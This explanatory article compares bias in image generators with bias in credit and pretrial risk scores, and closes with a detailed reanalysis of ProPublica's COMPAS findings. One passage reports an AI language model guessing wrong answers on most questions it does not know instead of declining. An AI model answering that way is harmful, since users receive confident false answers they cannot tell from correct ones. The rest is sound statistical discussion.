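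odds of a man = starting odds × r^w

The starting odds are those without any prompt, r is how many times better a picture of a man fits the word "banker" than a picture of a woman does, and w is the guidance scale. With even starting odds and r = 1.5, a scale of 1 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60% men. A scale of 3 gives 77%, and a scale of 7 gives 94%. Users raise the scale to make pictures match the prompt more closely, but this also shifts the gender balance.

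Kim and colleagues measured smaller shifts than the arithmetic above would give. They compared low and high guidance scales across 100 combinations of occupation and prompt. In occupations that are mostly male in reality, raising the scale increased the male share 75% of the time on the model SD3 and 96% of the time on the newer FLUX.2. When the share rose, it rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points on SD3 and 18.2 on FLUX.2. The effect was less consistent for jobs held mostly by women, and on FLUX.2 a higher scale strengthened the female majority only 40% of the time. The number of steps used to generate an image also matters. In tests on datasets with a known imbalance, *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that using few steps reduced the bias and using many amplified it.

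The cutoff in a scoring model can have a similar effect to the guidance scale in a generator. Suppose everyone in one group scores 541 and everyone in another scores 539, with default risks of 13.4% and 14.2%. The lender with a cutoff of 540 approves all of the first group and none of the second.

In a less extreme case, the groups average 560 and 550 points, and about two-thirds of each group score within 20 points of their average. A borrower at 560 has a default risk of about 7%, and one at 550 about 10%. If the scores follow a bell curve, a lender with a cutoff of 540 approves 84% of the first group and 69% of the second, so a difference of 3 percentage points in risk leads to a difference of 15 percentage points in approvals. The size of this effect depends on the cutoff. At 500, the lender would approve more than 99% of both groups.

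Generators and scoring models fail for some of the same reasons, but not all. An image generator can vary its pictures by sampling, so nothing forces it to draw only men. A lender must approve or reject each applicant, and a cutoff can produce unequal approval rates across groups even if every score is accurate. Studying image generators cannot settle whether that inequality is unfair.

### The evidence for amplification

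Generators can exaggerate real-world imbalances as well as reproduce them. In Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023), the Bloomberg journalists Dina Bass and Leonardo Nicoletti described using Stable Diffusion to create more than 5,000 images of people in seven high-paying and seven low-paying jobs. Men with lighter skin dominated the high-paying jobs, while women and people with darker skin appeared more often in the low-paying ones. About 3% of the pictured judges were women, compared with 34% of judges in the United States. Bass acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect because the model's training images came from around the world.

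That analysis covers an early model that is now dated, but later studies found similar patterns in other models. *Bias in Generative AI* (Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues, 2024) tested Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, and found biases against women and African Americans that were stronger than in labour statistics or Google images. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial image models on 75 occupations. Men appeared in 93% of the pictures for stereotypically male jobs, compared with 81% of the workers in American data. For jobs without a strong stereotype, men appeared in 68% of the pictures and made up 50% of the workers.

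Contreras works for a company that makes the testing software, and used language models to look up the labour statistics, but the differences between image models are still informative. Amazon's Nova Canvas showed men in 64% of its pictures for male-stereotyped jobs, which is more balanced than the workforce, so amplification is avoidable.

Newer models are not reliably better. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. The share of men rose from 77% in the oldest model to 81% in SDXL, then fell to 70% in SD 3 Medium. In all four models, the share of women was lower than in American labour data, by an average of 20 to 31 percentage points.

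Their results also complicate the explanation that models exaggerate real majorities. Women hold 82% of American social work jobs, yet 71% to 80% of the social workers drawn by the three older models were men. A model that only exaggerated the real majority would have drawn almost no men. An automatic classifier judged gender from the pictures, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 48 of 50 images. That check is too small to rule out some error, but the errors would have to be enormous to reverse a majority of this size. These models apparently tended to draw men in general, in addition to any tendency to exaggerate majorities.

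Measured bias also depends on the baseline. Bloomberg compared generated pictures with the workforce, but a model learns from pictures and captions. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's output with its training data across 62 occupations. At first the model seemed to exaggerate gender imbalances by 12.6 percentage points. They then noticed that captions often mention gender when it is unusual for the occupation. Among training pictures of mechanics, captions stated the gender for 68% of those showing women and 30% of those showing men.

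A prompt that says only "mechanic" is therefore closer to the training captions that don't mention gender, and the pictures with those captions show more men. When Seshadri and colleagues restricted the comparison to captions that resembled the prompts and did not mention gender, the apparent amplification fell to about 4 points. Most of it came from the mismatch between the prompts and the training captions. Developers of scoring models can make a similar mistake if they train on one population, such as existing customers, and apply the score to another.

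None of this shows that credit scores exaggerate differences in risk, and logistic regression makes that less likely across the training data as a whole. In standard logistic regression with an intercept, the average predicted risk equals the actual default rate in that data, so if 10% of the borrowers defaulted, the predictions average 10%. Predictions for a particular group can still be too high or too low, so a lender would need to check each group separately.

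### Copying decisions or predicting outcomes

Stereotypes carry over most easily when a scoring model learns from past human decisions. Shane writes that many AIs predict what humans would have done instead of looking for the best solution. If the humans made flawed decisions, she adds, "perfect success would be to imitate those decisions exactly, flaws and all".

Suppose loan officers approved 80 of 100 applicants from one racial group and 60 of 100 from another, although the two groups had identical finances. Most of the second group live in a district where few of the first group do. If a developer removes race from the data and trains a model to reproduce the officers' decisions, the model will take points off for living in that district because this helps it match the refusals. If the developer then tests the model against other decisions by the same officers, reproducing their bias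 will raise its measured accuracy.

Now suppose the developer trains the same formula on repayment. If 90% of borrowers in each group repaid, the district does not help predict default, and its weight should fall to roughly zero. This assumes fair and complete records, which lenders often lack. Still, reproducing the officers' prejudice no longer improves the model's measured performance, as it did in the first version.

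Hiring software often falls into the first category. The Physics World review of Shane's book describes how a model trained on successful CVs at a company with few women may reject applicants whose CVs mention women's colleges or girls' football. A text generator also learns by imitating what people have produced, so its stereotypes are a reasonable warning that hiring software may have similar ones. The same applies to a language model that a lender uses to judge applications, although only experiments can show whether its stereotypes affect its decisions.

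The usual credit scorecard predicts missed payments, and the Public Safety Assessment predicts missed court dates and new arrests. Shane's question therefore does not describe them well, and the inference from generators to these models is weaker. But the distinction between outcomes and human decisions is less clear for bail than for lending, because an arrest is partly a police officer's decision.

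## Why errors in lending and bail decisions are hard to see

Most credit and pretrial scores predict outcomes such as whether someone will default or be arrested again. Their mistakes are hard to find because a single outcome is almost no evidence of whether the predicted probability was right, and the most informative outcomes are often missing from the records or recorded wrongly.

### One case cannot refute a risk score

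Suppose a tool gives a defendant a 30% risk of rearrest, and police arrest him again a month after his release. The tool may still have been right, since a 30% risk means that police will rearrest about 30 of every 100 people with that score. A single case could prove a score wrong only if the score were 0% or 100%.

The arrest is some evidence against the tool's estimate. If the tool's estimate was 30% and a critic thinks the true risk for people like him is 60%, the arrest was twice as likely on the critic's figure. An observer who found both figures equally plausible should now favour the critic by 2 to 1. But if the next defendant with the same score is not arrested, that favours the tool by 7 to 4, and the two cases together leave the observer close to even odds.

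Errors in risk estimates can be detected only across many cases. If 100 defendants each have a true rearrest risk of 30%, between 21 and 39 of them will be rearrested about 95% of the time. A true risk of 35% would usually produce a number in that range too, so 100 cases are too few to detect the difference. With 2,000 defendants, the range is about 560 to 640, while a true risk of 35% would produce about 700 rearrests.

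Even a correct total can hide errors that cancel out. If half of those 2,000 defendants had a true risk of 20% and the other half 40%, police would still rearrest about 600, or 30%. An analyst would find the errors only by dividing the defendants into the right groups. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* divided defendants this way to test COMPAS for bias against particular groups.

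Because the Public Safety Assessment's formula is published, a defendant can add up their score by hand. But the formula doesn't show whether being 21 should add two points, which depends on what happened in thousands of other cases.

### Refused applicants and detained defendants

Having many decisions to review doesn't make errors easier to see if the outcomes are missing. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves 700, and 35 of those borrowers default. Of the 300 applicants it refused, 200 would have repaid, but the lender doesn't know this.

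| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Refused | 200 (unknown to the lender) | 100 (unknown to the lender) | 300 |

The lender's books show a default rate of 5% but none of the 200 mistaken refusals. Those refusals are 23% of the 865 applicants who would have repaid, but the lender can't calculate this false positive rate. If only 10 of the refused applicants would have repaid, the rate would be about 1.5% and the books would be the same.

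*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for hearings only if the judge releases them. Suppose a court detains 200 people, of whom 120 would have attended every hearing and committed no crime. The records contain no missed hearings or new arrests in the community for the 120 or for the other 80, because none of them had the opportunity. But a mistaken release produces an arrest report and sometimes a victim. Judges who hear only about mistaken releases have a reason to detain more people, which would hide more mistaken detentions.

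*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that a lender observes repayment only if it approves the applicant and the applicant accepts its terms. The applicant's decision may depend on things the lender doesn't know, such as a cheaper offer elsewhere.

The missing outcomes affect audits as well as training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing credit models only on approved applicants gave misleading estimates of their accuracy and fairness for all applicants. A bank that examines only its borrowers cannot tell whether it is refusing creditworthy people from one neighbourhood.

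A check on refused applicants can also be circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small businesses in Malaysia, applied a scorecard trained on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones. None scored as low risk, which the study interpreted as a sign that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. But the scorecard had no repayment records for these applicants, so the result shows only that its scores agreed with the earlier decisions. They might also have agreed if both were wrong in the same way.

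In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used simulated borrowers, whose behaviour they knew, to show how misleading such tests can be. When tested on previously accepted applicants, a scorecard seemed to pick borrowers who defaulted about 1.4% of the time, but the borrowers it picked from new applicants defaulted about 21% of the time. On real loans from Monedo, a lender where several of the researchers had worked, the typical error in the estimated default rate was smaller, at about 3.6 percentage points, but still large enough that it could make a profitable loan book lose money.

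### Filling in the missing outcomes

Credit analysts often try reject inference, which means guessing how refused applicants would have behaved and adding those guesses to the training data. The crudest version treats every refusal as a default, which would mislabel 200 reliable payers as defaulters in the example above. Other versions use the existing model's predictions. This can work if past decisions depended only on facts in the data, but not if staff also rejected people for reasons missing from it, such as a court judgment for debt. A method called parcelling assumes that refused applicants are riskier than approved ones with similar scores, but someone has to decide how much riskier.

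Monedo had approved some loans at random, so Kozodoi and colleagues could check these methods against actual outcomes. A model that ignored refused applicants ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 80% of the time. Treating every refusal as a default reduced this to 67%. The researchers' own method, which guesses outcomes only for selected refused applicants, raised it to 82%, and most of the others barely changed it or lowered it. Improving the test helped more than changing the model. When the researchers included probable outcomes for refused applicants in the test, the error in the estimated default rate fell from 3.6 points to 1.3.

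*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions that allow an exact answer. The first is that past decisions depended only on recorded facts and randomness. The second is that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. A strict cutoff violates the second assumption because a lender that has always refused people with credit scores below 540 has no loans at 520 to learn from.

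Weaker assumptions may still give a useful range. From its records alone, the lender can tell only that it made between 0 and 300 mistaken refusals. If it assumes that refused applicants are at least as likely to default as its borrowers, but no more than ten times as likely, the refused applicants' default rate must be between 5% and 50%, so between 150 and 285 of them would have repaid.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using agreement among experts to fill in some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that this approach assumes the types of cases that decision-makers consistently reject would have turned out badly. But loan officers may also agree because they share a prejudice, and the method could then record applicants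 they rejected out of prejudice as having defaulted. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that analysts can also use their approach to check for this kind of discrimination.

Disagreement among decision-makers can make these errors easier to see. Lakkaraju and colleagues use it in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, while a stricter judge releases 80 of 100, of whom 15 are rearrested. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 and removes the ten the model rates riskiest. If 13 of the remaining 80 were rearrested, the model did slightly better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. The analyst knows all 80 outcomes because the lenient judge released them all. A real comparison would need far more cases, since chance could easily explain a difference of two.

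The method works even if judges notice things that the data omit, but only if cases are assigned to judges more or less at random. It cannot evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. Analysts can estimate the effect of such a policy by extending the trend across judges. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see rearrest rates of 16%, 18% and 20% among the people they release, a judge who released everyone might see 22%. That would be 22 rearrests per 100 defendants, compared with 18 for the judge who releases 90%, so about four of the ten people that judge detains would have been rearrested if released, and six would not. The estimate depends on the trend continuing above a 90% release rate, where there are no data.

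Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for the missing outcomes. They report that the correction made their algorithms' predictions more accurate and removed the discrimination they had measured. The approach is harder to apply to credit, because borrowers choose where to apply and a lenient lender may attract riskier borrowers. A fully automated lender also has no strict and lenient loan officers to compare.

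The method that needs the fewest assumptions is to approve some refused applicants at random. If the lender in the example approved 60 of the 300 refused applicants this way and 40 repaid, it could estimate that about 200 of the 300 would have repaid, plus or minus roughly 35. But if each repaid loan earned $1,000 and each default lost $6,000, the trial would cost the lender $80,000. Such data are rare, and a court could hardly release people it considers dangerous just to collect them.

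The trial would also show that refusing the group was the right commercial decision. Lending to all 300 would have earned $200,000 from the repayers and lost $600,000 on the defaulters. The 200 refusals were mistakes in the sense that those people would have repaid, but the lender could not have avoided those mistakes without a score it could use to distinguish repayers from defaulters.

### Arrest records and actual offending

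Releasing some defendants at random could supply missing outcomes, but it would not correct errors in the recorded outcomes. Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups commit an offence after release, and an offence leads to arrest 50% of the time in one group and 80% of the time in the other. The recorded rearrest rates will be 15% and 24%.

A model trained on these records will rate the second group as 1.6 times as risky, and later arrests will appear to confirm it. The scores may be calibrated, meaning that people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate whatever their group. But they still overstate how likely the second group is to offend relative to the first, because both groups offend at the same rate.

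Collecting more records of the same kind would only make the estimates of 15% and 24% more precise. Adding more facts about each person can increase the error. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widespread belief that extra data never makes a prediction worse. If the two groups are equal in size and differ only in where they live, a model that ignores the district will give everyone a risk of 19.5%. Adding the district improves its predictions of arrest but falsely implies that the groups offend at different rates.

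*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines these gaps using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police recorded in 16 American states from 2007 to 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
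|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For assault and robbery, police were considerably more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders, so a score trained on these arrests could understate the relative risk of violence from Black offenders. For drug and traffic offences, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence of the opposite bias, because police go looking for these crimes and minorities face a higher risk of arrest. The direction of the error in a score that predicts any new arrest therefore depends partly on the mix of offences.

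Much of the racial gap in assault arrests came from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. A score trained on data from both cities would tend to understate the risk in Memphis even if it treated the races identically. Police may devote fewer resources to places like Memphis, or residents there may trust the police less and be less willing to help, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

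These incidents also leave out crimes that nobody reported. A national survey suggests that victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. If 40% of assaults reach the police and half of those lead to an arrest, only 20% of all assaults lead to an arrest. Underreporting distorts a score's inputs as well as its target, since a defendant's criminal record consists of past offences that the police discovered.

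Some researchers and developers answer that arrests for violent crime are a fairly reliable guide to offending. Police have less discretion over them than over drug arrests, and the racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches the descriptions victims give in surveys. This evidence, along with the small racial gaps for murder and rape, is a good reason to use violent arrests rather than all arrests when testing a tool for racial bias. But arrests can miss many offenses even when the rates are similar for two races. Police made arrests in only about a quarter of recorded rapes, so a score based on arrests may underestimate the danger from sex offenders of any race.

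Lenders have more reliable outcome data than courts, because they know when a borrower misses a payment. They mainly lack outcomes for the applicants they turned away, while courts have both missing outcomes and unreliable arrest records.

### As generators' errors become less obvious

Generative models' mistakes used to look very different from those of scoring models, but the difference is shrinking. An invented date or court case can look as convincing as a real one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that the model had a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its highest effort setting, meaning that it guessed on 59% of the factual questions it did not know the answer to.

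When the model does not answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of declining. This does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. If it answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, it would answer about 24 of the other 40 incorrectly and decline to answer 16. The user would receive 84 answers without knowing which 24 were wrong. The test does not measure how plausible the wrong answers are, but a wrong name or date rarely looks absurd to someone who does not know the correct one.

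The guessing has not fallen steadily either. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92% for the previous model, but the November model guessed more often than Astra. OpenAI's own figures, which use a different measure, are far lower. Fortune (2026) reported that the launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later 2%. Ordinary users cannot judge such figures from their own conversations, so they depend on statistics from testers, much as loan applicants do.

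Generated pictures and text now often contain errors that users could check but have no reason to suspect. A reader who does suspect an invented date can look it up in a reference book and show that it is wrong. No one can check an estimate of a defendant's risk of rearrest this way, because no book lists the true risk.

Shane noticed a similar change in facial recognition soon after her book appeared. She had worried that the technology did not work, but told VentureBeat that "now it kind of works, and that's also a problem". When a system works better, people can start to use it for more serious purposes and check it less.

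As AI-generated pictures show fewer obvious mistakes, people may wrongly assume that every system called AI has improved, including credit and bail scoring models whose formulas nobody has changed. The quality of the pictures reveals little about a particular bank's scorecard, and the bank still does not know which of the people it refused would have repaid. Better pictures therefore don't reduce the need to test credit and bail scores.

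## ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk tool that judges in several American states consult, made different kinds of mistakes about Black and white defendants. The reporters compared thousands of scores with later arrest records and counted the mistakes in each group.

### The tool and its use in Broward County

Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant, makes COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Tim Brennan, then a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded the company in 1989.

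COMPAS scores come from 137 questions, according to *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that announced ProPublica's findings. Defendants answer some of the questions, and the answers to the rest come from criminal records. The questionnaire asks whether a parent ever went to jail, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and whether the defendant agrees that "a hungry person has a right to steal", but it does not ask about race.

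Each score uses only some of the answers. Northpointe's guide for practitioners lists criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency as the main inputs to the general recidivism scale, which predicts a new offence within two years. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes that the guide describes the violent recidivism scale as a weighted sum of five variables, including age. COMPAS also rates nearly two dozen "needs", such as substance abuse and social isolation, which officials can use to choose treatment.

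The risk scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores only rank defendants against a comparison group, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of rearrest.

Broward County, Florida, adopted COMPAS in 2008. Its jails were overcrowded, and instead of building another one, the sheriff's office wanted to identify people whom judges could safely release. Judges received the scores before deciding on release, but they did not have to follow them. John Hurley, who handled most of these hearings, told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

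### From public records to error rates

ProPublica chose Broward because it was a large county that used COMPAS before trial, in a state with strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office supplied scores for all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters excluded assessments made at parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 pretrial defendants.

The reporters then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Misspelt names and wrong dates produced some false matches. When they checked a random sample of 400 cases, they found errors in 3.75%.

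ProPublica counted a new offence as recidivism if it led to a jail booking within two years, a period it took from Northpointe's guide. It left out traffic tickets, arrests for missing court and charges for crimes committed before the assessment. It excluded time in custody from the two years. It also dropped people it could not follow for long enough, which left 7,214 defendants.

For its main comparison, ProPublica merged medium and high scores into one "higher risk" group. It cited Northpointe's guide, which says that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The results for Black and white defendants were as follows.

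| | Low score | Medium or high score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Among people with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants had a medium or high score. This false positive rate of 44.8% (ProPublica printed 44.9%) was nearly twice the 23.5% rate for white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among people with a new arrest, 532 of 1,901 Black defendants had a low score. This false negative rate of 28.0% was much lower than the 47.7% rate for white defendants (461 of 966).

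Chance cannot explain the gap in false positive rates, which is about 13 times its standard error. Twice the standard error is usually enough to rule out chance. The matching errors cannot explain the gap either. Even if 3.75% of each group's records were wrong and every mistake had exaggerated the gap, the corrected rates would still be about 40% and 28%.

A false positive in this table does not mean a wrongful detention. The 805 Black defendants counted as false positives all spent two years outside jail without a new arrest, so even those detained at first were eventually released. ProPublica found only a slight correlation between higher scores and longer detention before trial. It noted that people with high scores may also be poorer and struggle to pay for their release.

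### A mistake in the two-year file

Matias Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, examined ProPublica's data independently of his job. His paper *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) explains that the reporters kept a defendant in their file if they could follow that person for two years or if police arrested that person again within two years. Their records ended on 1 April 2016, so anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 could enter the file only through a new arrest.

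This rule wrongly included 998 people, all of whom had new arrests. Removing them lowers the two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. Barenstein recalculated the main statistics for each race.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
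| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

Correcting the mistake doesn't change ProPublica's central finding. The false positive rates stay exactly the same because they count only people with no new arrest, and the mistake added none of those. The false negative rates barely change because the people it added had much the same mix of scores as the others who were rearrested.

The correction more seriously undermines ProPublica's account of how well COMPAS works. ProPublica reported that the tool correctly predicted recidivism 61% of the time, but that figure was its positive predictive value, the share of people with medium or high scores whom police rearrested. In the corrected data, that share is 52%.

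Overall accuracy, which also counts correct low scores, was about 65% in the original file and 66% in the corrected one. Giving everyone in the corrected file a low score would have been right 64% of the time.

A fairer test of COMPAS is whether it ranks people in the right order. ProPublica measured this with concordance, the chance that the riskier of two people has the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. The three risk bands gave 63.6%, and the full scale from 1 to 10 gave 66.4%. Northpointe had reported 68% in its own study, which described 70% as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy. ProPublica ran this test on 10,314 defendants without applying the faulty two-year filter. Concordance was almost the same for white defendants (62.5%) and Black defendants (62.3%).

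COMPAS can rank people about equally well within each race and still have very different false positive rates for Black and white defendants, because those rates also depend on how many people in each group score above the cutoff. Black defendants' scores were spread fairly evenly from 1 to 10, while white defendants clustered at the bottom, with almost 30% receiving a 1.

The violent recidivism score showed a similar racial gap, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. *Machine Bias* called this score "remarkably unreliable" because only 20% of the people it supposedly predicted would commit violent crimes were arrested for one. But that group included everyone with a medium score, which is hardly a prediction of violence. About 8% of people with low scores were arrested for a violent crime, so the score did roughly separate riskier defendants from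 safer ones.

### The claim of 45%

Black defendants in Broward had more prior offences on average, which might have explained their higher scores. ProPublica tested this with a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. The regression estimated each person's chance of a medium or high score from their race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, type of charge and whether police later rearrested them. ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to receive a higher score.

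The 45% figure describes one comparison. The regression's baseline is a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and is not later rearrested. His sum in the formula is −1.526, which gives a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. For an otherwise identical Black man, the sum is 0.477 higher and the chance is 25.9%, or 1.45 times as high. If both men had five prior offences, their chances would be about 45% and 57%. The Black man would then be only 26% more likely to get a medium or high score, although the gap would have grown from 8 to 12 percentage points.

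Age was a stronger factor than race in the regression. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a higher score. Women were 19% more likely than comparable men to get one, even though 47.5% of women with high scores were arrested again, compared with 61.2% of men with high scores. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward did not use it.

The regression shows that the listed facts do not account for the whole racial gap, but it does not show that COMPAS uses race. ProPublica had no record of defendants' answers about their friends, drug use or childhood. If those answers differed between Black and white defendants, their scores would differ too.

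Age may also explain part of the gap. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) used public data to reconstruct parts of the COMPAS formula. They found that the score does not fall in a straight line with age, contrary to what Northpointe had said. After they subtracted their estimate of age's effect, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race.

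ProPublica's regression put an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old in the same age band. If scores drop steeply between those ages, and the Black defendants in the band were younger on average, an effect of age would appear in the regression as an effect of race. Barenstein also points out that ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of the date of assessment, which made every defendant look at least a year too old.

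Rudin and colleagues could not see the real formula, so their reconstruction is also an inference. But it offers a plausible alternative to the claim that race itself raised the scores.

A more recent reanalysis, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), supports that claim. They used three statistical methods to compare Black defendants with other defendants whose recorded characteristics were similar. Black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher, depending on the method, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that race caused the difference.

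However, their methods can balance only the characteristics in the data. ProPublica's public file has 53 columns for each defendant, according to the teaching case study *Predicting Crime*, but it omits the answers to the questionnaire. The finding therefore has the same weakness as ProPublica's regression. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that models such as COMPAS worsen the bias in their training data. But they treat ProPublica's file as that training data, when it contains scores from a finished product. Their result on this point concerns models they trained themselves.

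### Borden and Prater

*Machine Bias* opens with the cases of two people. In 2014 Brisha Borden, who was 18, and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, in a Fort Lauderdale suburb. They dropped both when a woman ran after them, but a neighbour had already called the police. The summer before, police had caught Vernon Prater, 41, shoplifting tools worth $86.35. Prater had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, while Borden's record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours.

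ProPublica's article says COMPAS "got it exactly backward" with Borden and Prater. The algorithm rated Borden, who is Black, high risk and Prater, who is white, low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

The two cases made a statistical finding visible. Like Shane's six-legged cat, they look wrong to anyone, and they can shock readers who don't know what a false positive rate is. But two cases cannot show that a tool is biased.

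A reporter could easily find a pair like Borden and Prater in this data. In later figures covering 5,278 Black and white defendants, 211 Black defendants had high scores and no new arrest, while 408 white defendants had low scores and a new arrest, which makes about 86,000 possible pairs (211 × 408). Another 61 white defendants had high scores and no new arrest, and 473 Black defendants had low scores and a new arrest, which makes about 29,000 pairs with the races reversed. A reporter with the opposite thesis could have opened with one of those. The difference between the two totals is evidence of a racial difference, but it can't be seen in a single pair.

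The two scores are also less absurd than they first appear. Borden was 23 years younger than Prater, and youth raises COMPAS scores sharply. The general scale predicts any new offence, including a misdemeanour, so it does not show which of the two was more dangerous, though most readers were probably thinking about danger.

James Rivelli, 54, received a 3 despite a record that included aggravated assault and drug trafficking. "I am surprised it is so low," he told ProPublica. He had spent five years in a Massachusetts prison and guessed that Broward did not count that time, although assessments are supposed to include records from other states. Rudin and colleagues suspect that COMPAS scores are often miscomputed. A defendant who could see the inputs might spot this kind of mistake because he knows his own record.

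A score's effect on a particular decision is also hard to determine. Hurley raised the bond for Borden and her friend from a recommended $0 to $1,000 each, and they spent two nights in jail. He told ProPublica that he could not remember whether their scores had influenced him.

The scores' effect on sentencing is clearer in a Wisconsin case. In 2013 Judge James Babler called the COMPAS scores of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools, "about as bad as it could be". He rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and imposed two years in state prison. Brennan later testified in the case that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. Babler then cut the term to 18 months and said that he would probably have chosen 18 months if he had never seen the scores.

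### Objections to the design

In September 2016 the criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They argued that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and feared that the article would stall efforts to reduce imprisonment. They said they were not endorsing COMPAS. Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts' administrative office and had co-written a study that cleared the courts' own risk tool of racial bias.

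Critics objected that ProPublica had tested the tool on the wrong people. Northpointe developed its recidivism scales for people on probation or under other supervision after a conviction, but ProPublica kept only defendants awaiting trial. This is a good reason not to apply the results to probationers, but a poor defence of the scores in Broward. Officials there gave the scores to judges in pretrial hearings, and if the scales were unsuitable for those defendants, the county should not have been using them.

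Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had reduced the tool's three score bands to two. They recommended repeating the comparison with low and medium scores combined, so that only high scores counted as a warning. Their tables include the results of that comparison.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, medium or high scores | 42% | 22% |
| False positive rate, high scores only | 14% | 5% |
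| False negative rate, medium or high scores | 28% | 50% |
| False negative rate, high scores only | 62% | 80% |

The cutoff greatly affects the error rates, but changing it does not remove the racial gap. With the stricter cutoff, the false positive rate for Black defendants is nearly three times the rate for white defendants, rather than twice. ProPublica had also run this check and reported rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

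Their complaint about statistical significance is stronger. In a separate analysis, ProPublica found that white defendants with high scores were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as white defendants with low scores, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99, and concluded that the score performed differently for the two races. The p-value was 0.0578, so a difference at least this large would appear by chance almost 6% of the time if the score worked equally well for both. This misses the usual 5% standard, and Flores and colleagues argue that a sample of more than 10,000 calls for a much stricter one. ProPublica should not have drawn that conclusion, but its false positive and false negative rates do not depend on it.

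The deepest disagreement concerns the regression behind the 45% claim. ProPublica used later arrests to help explain earlier scores, which Flores and colleagues considered backwards. They used the scores to predict the arrests instead. Without the scores, being Black multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 1.45. Once they included the scores, the figure fell to 1.09, which was not significantly different from 1. In their view, a given score meant roughly the same risk whatever the defendant's race, so the tool was not biased.

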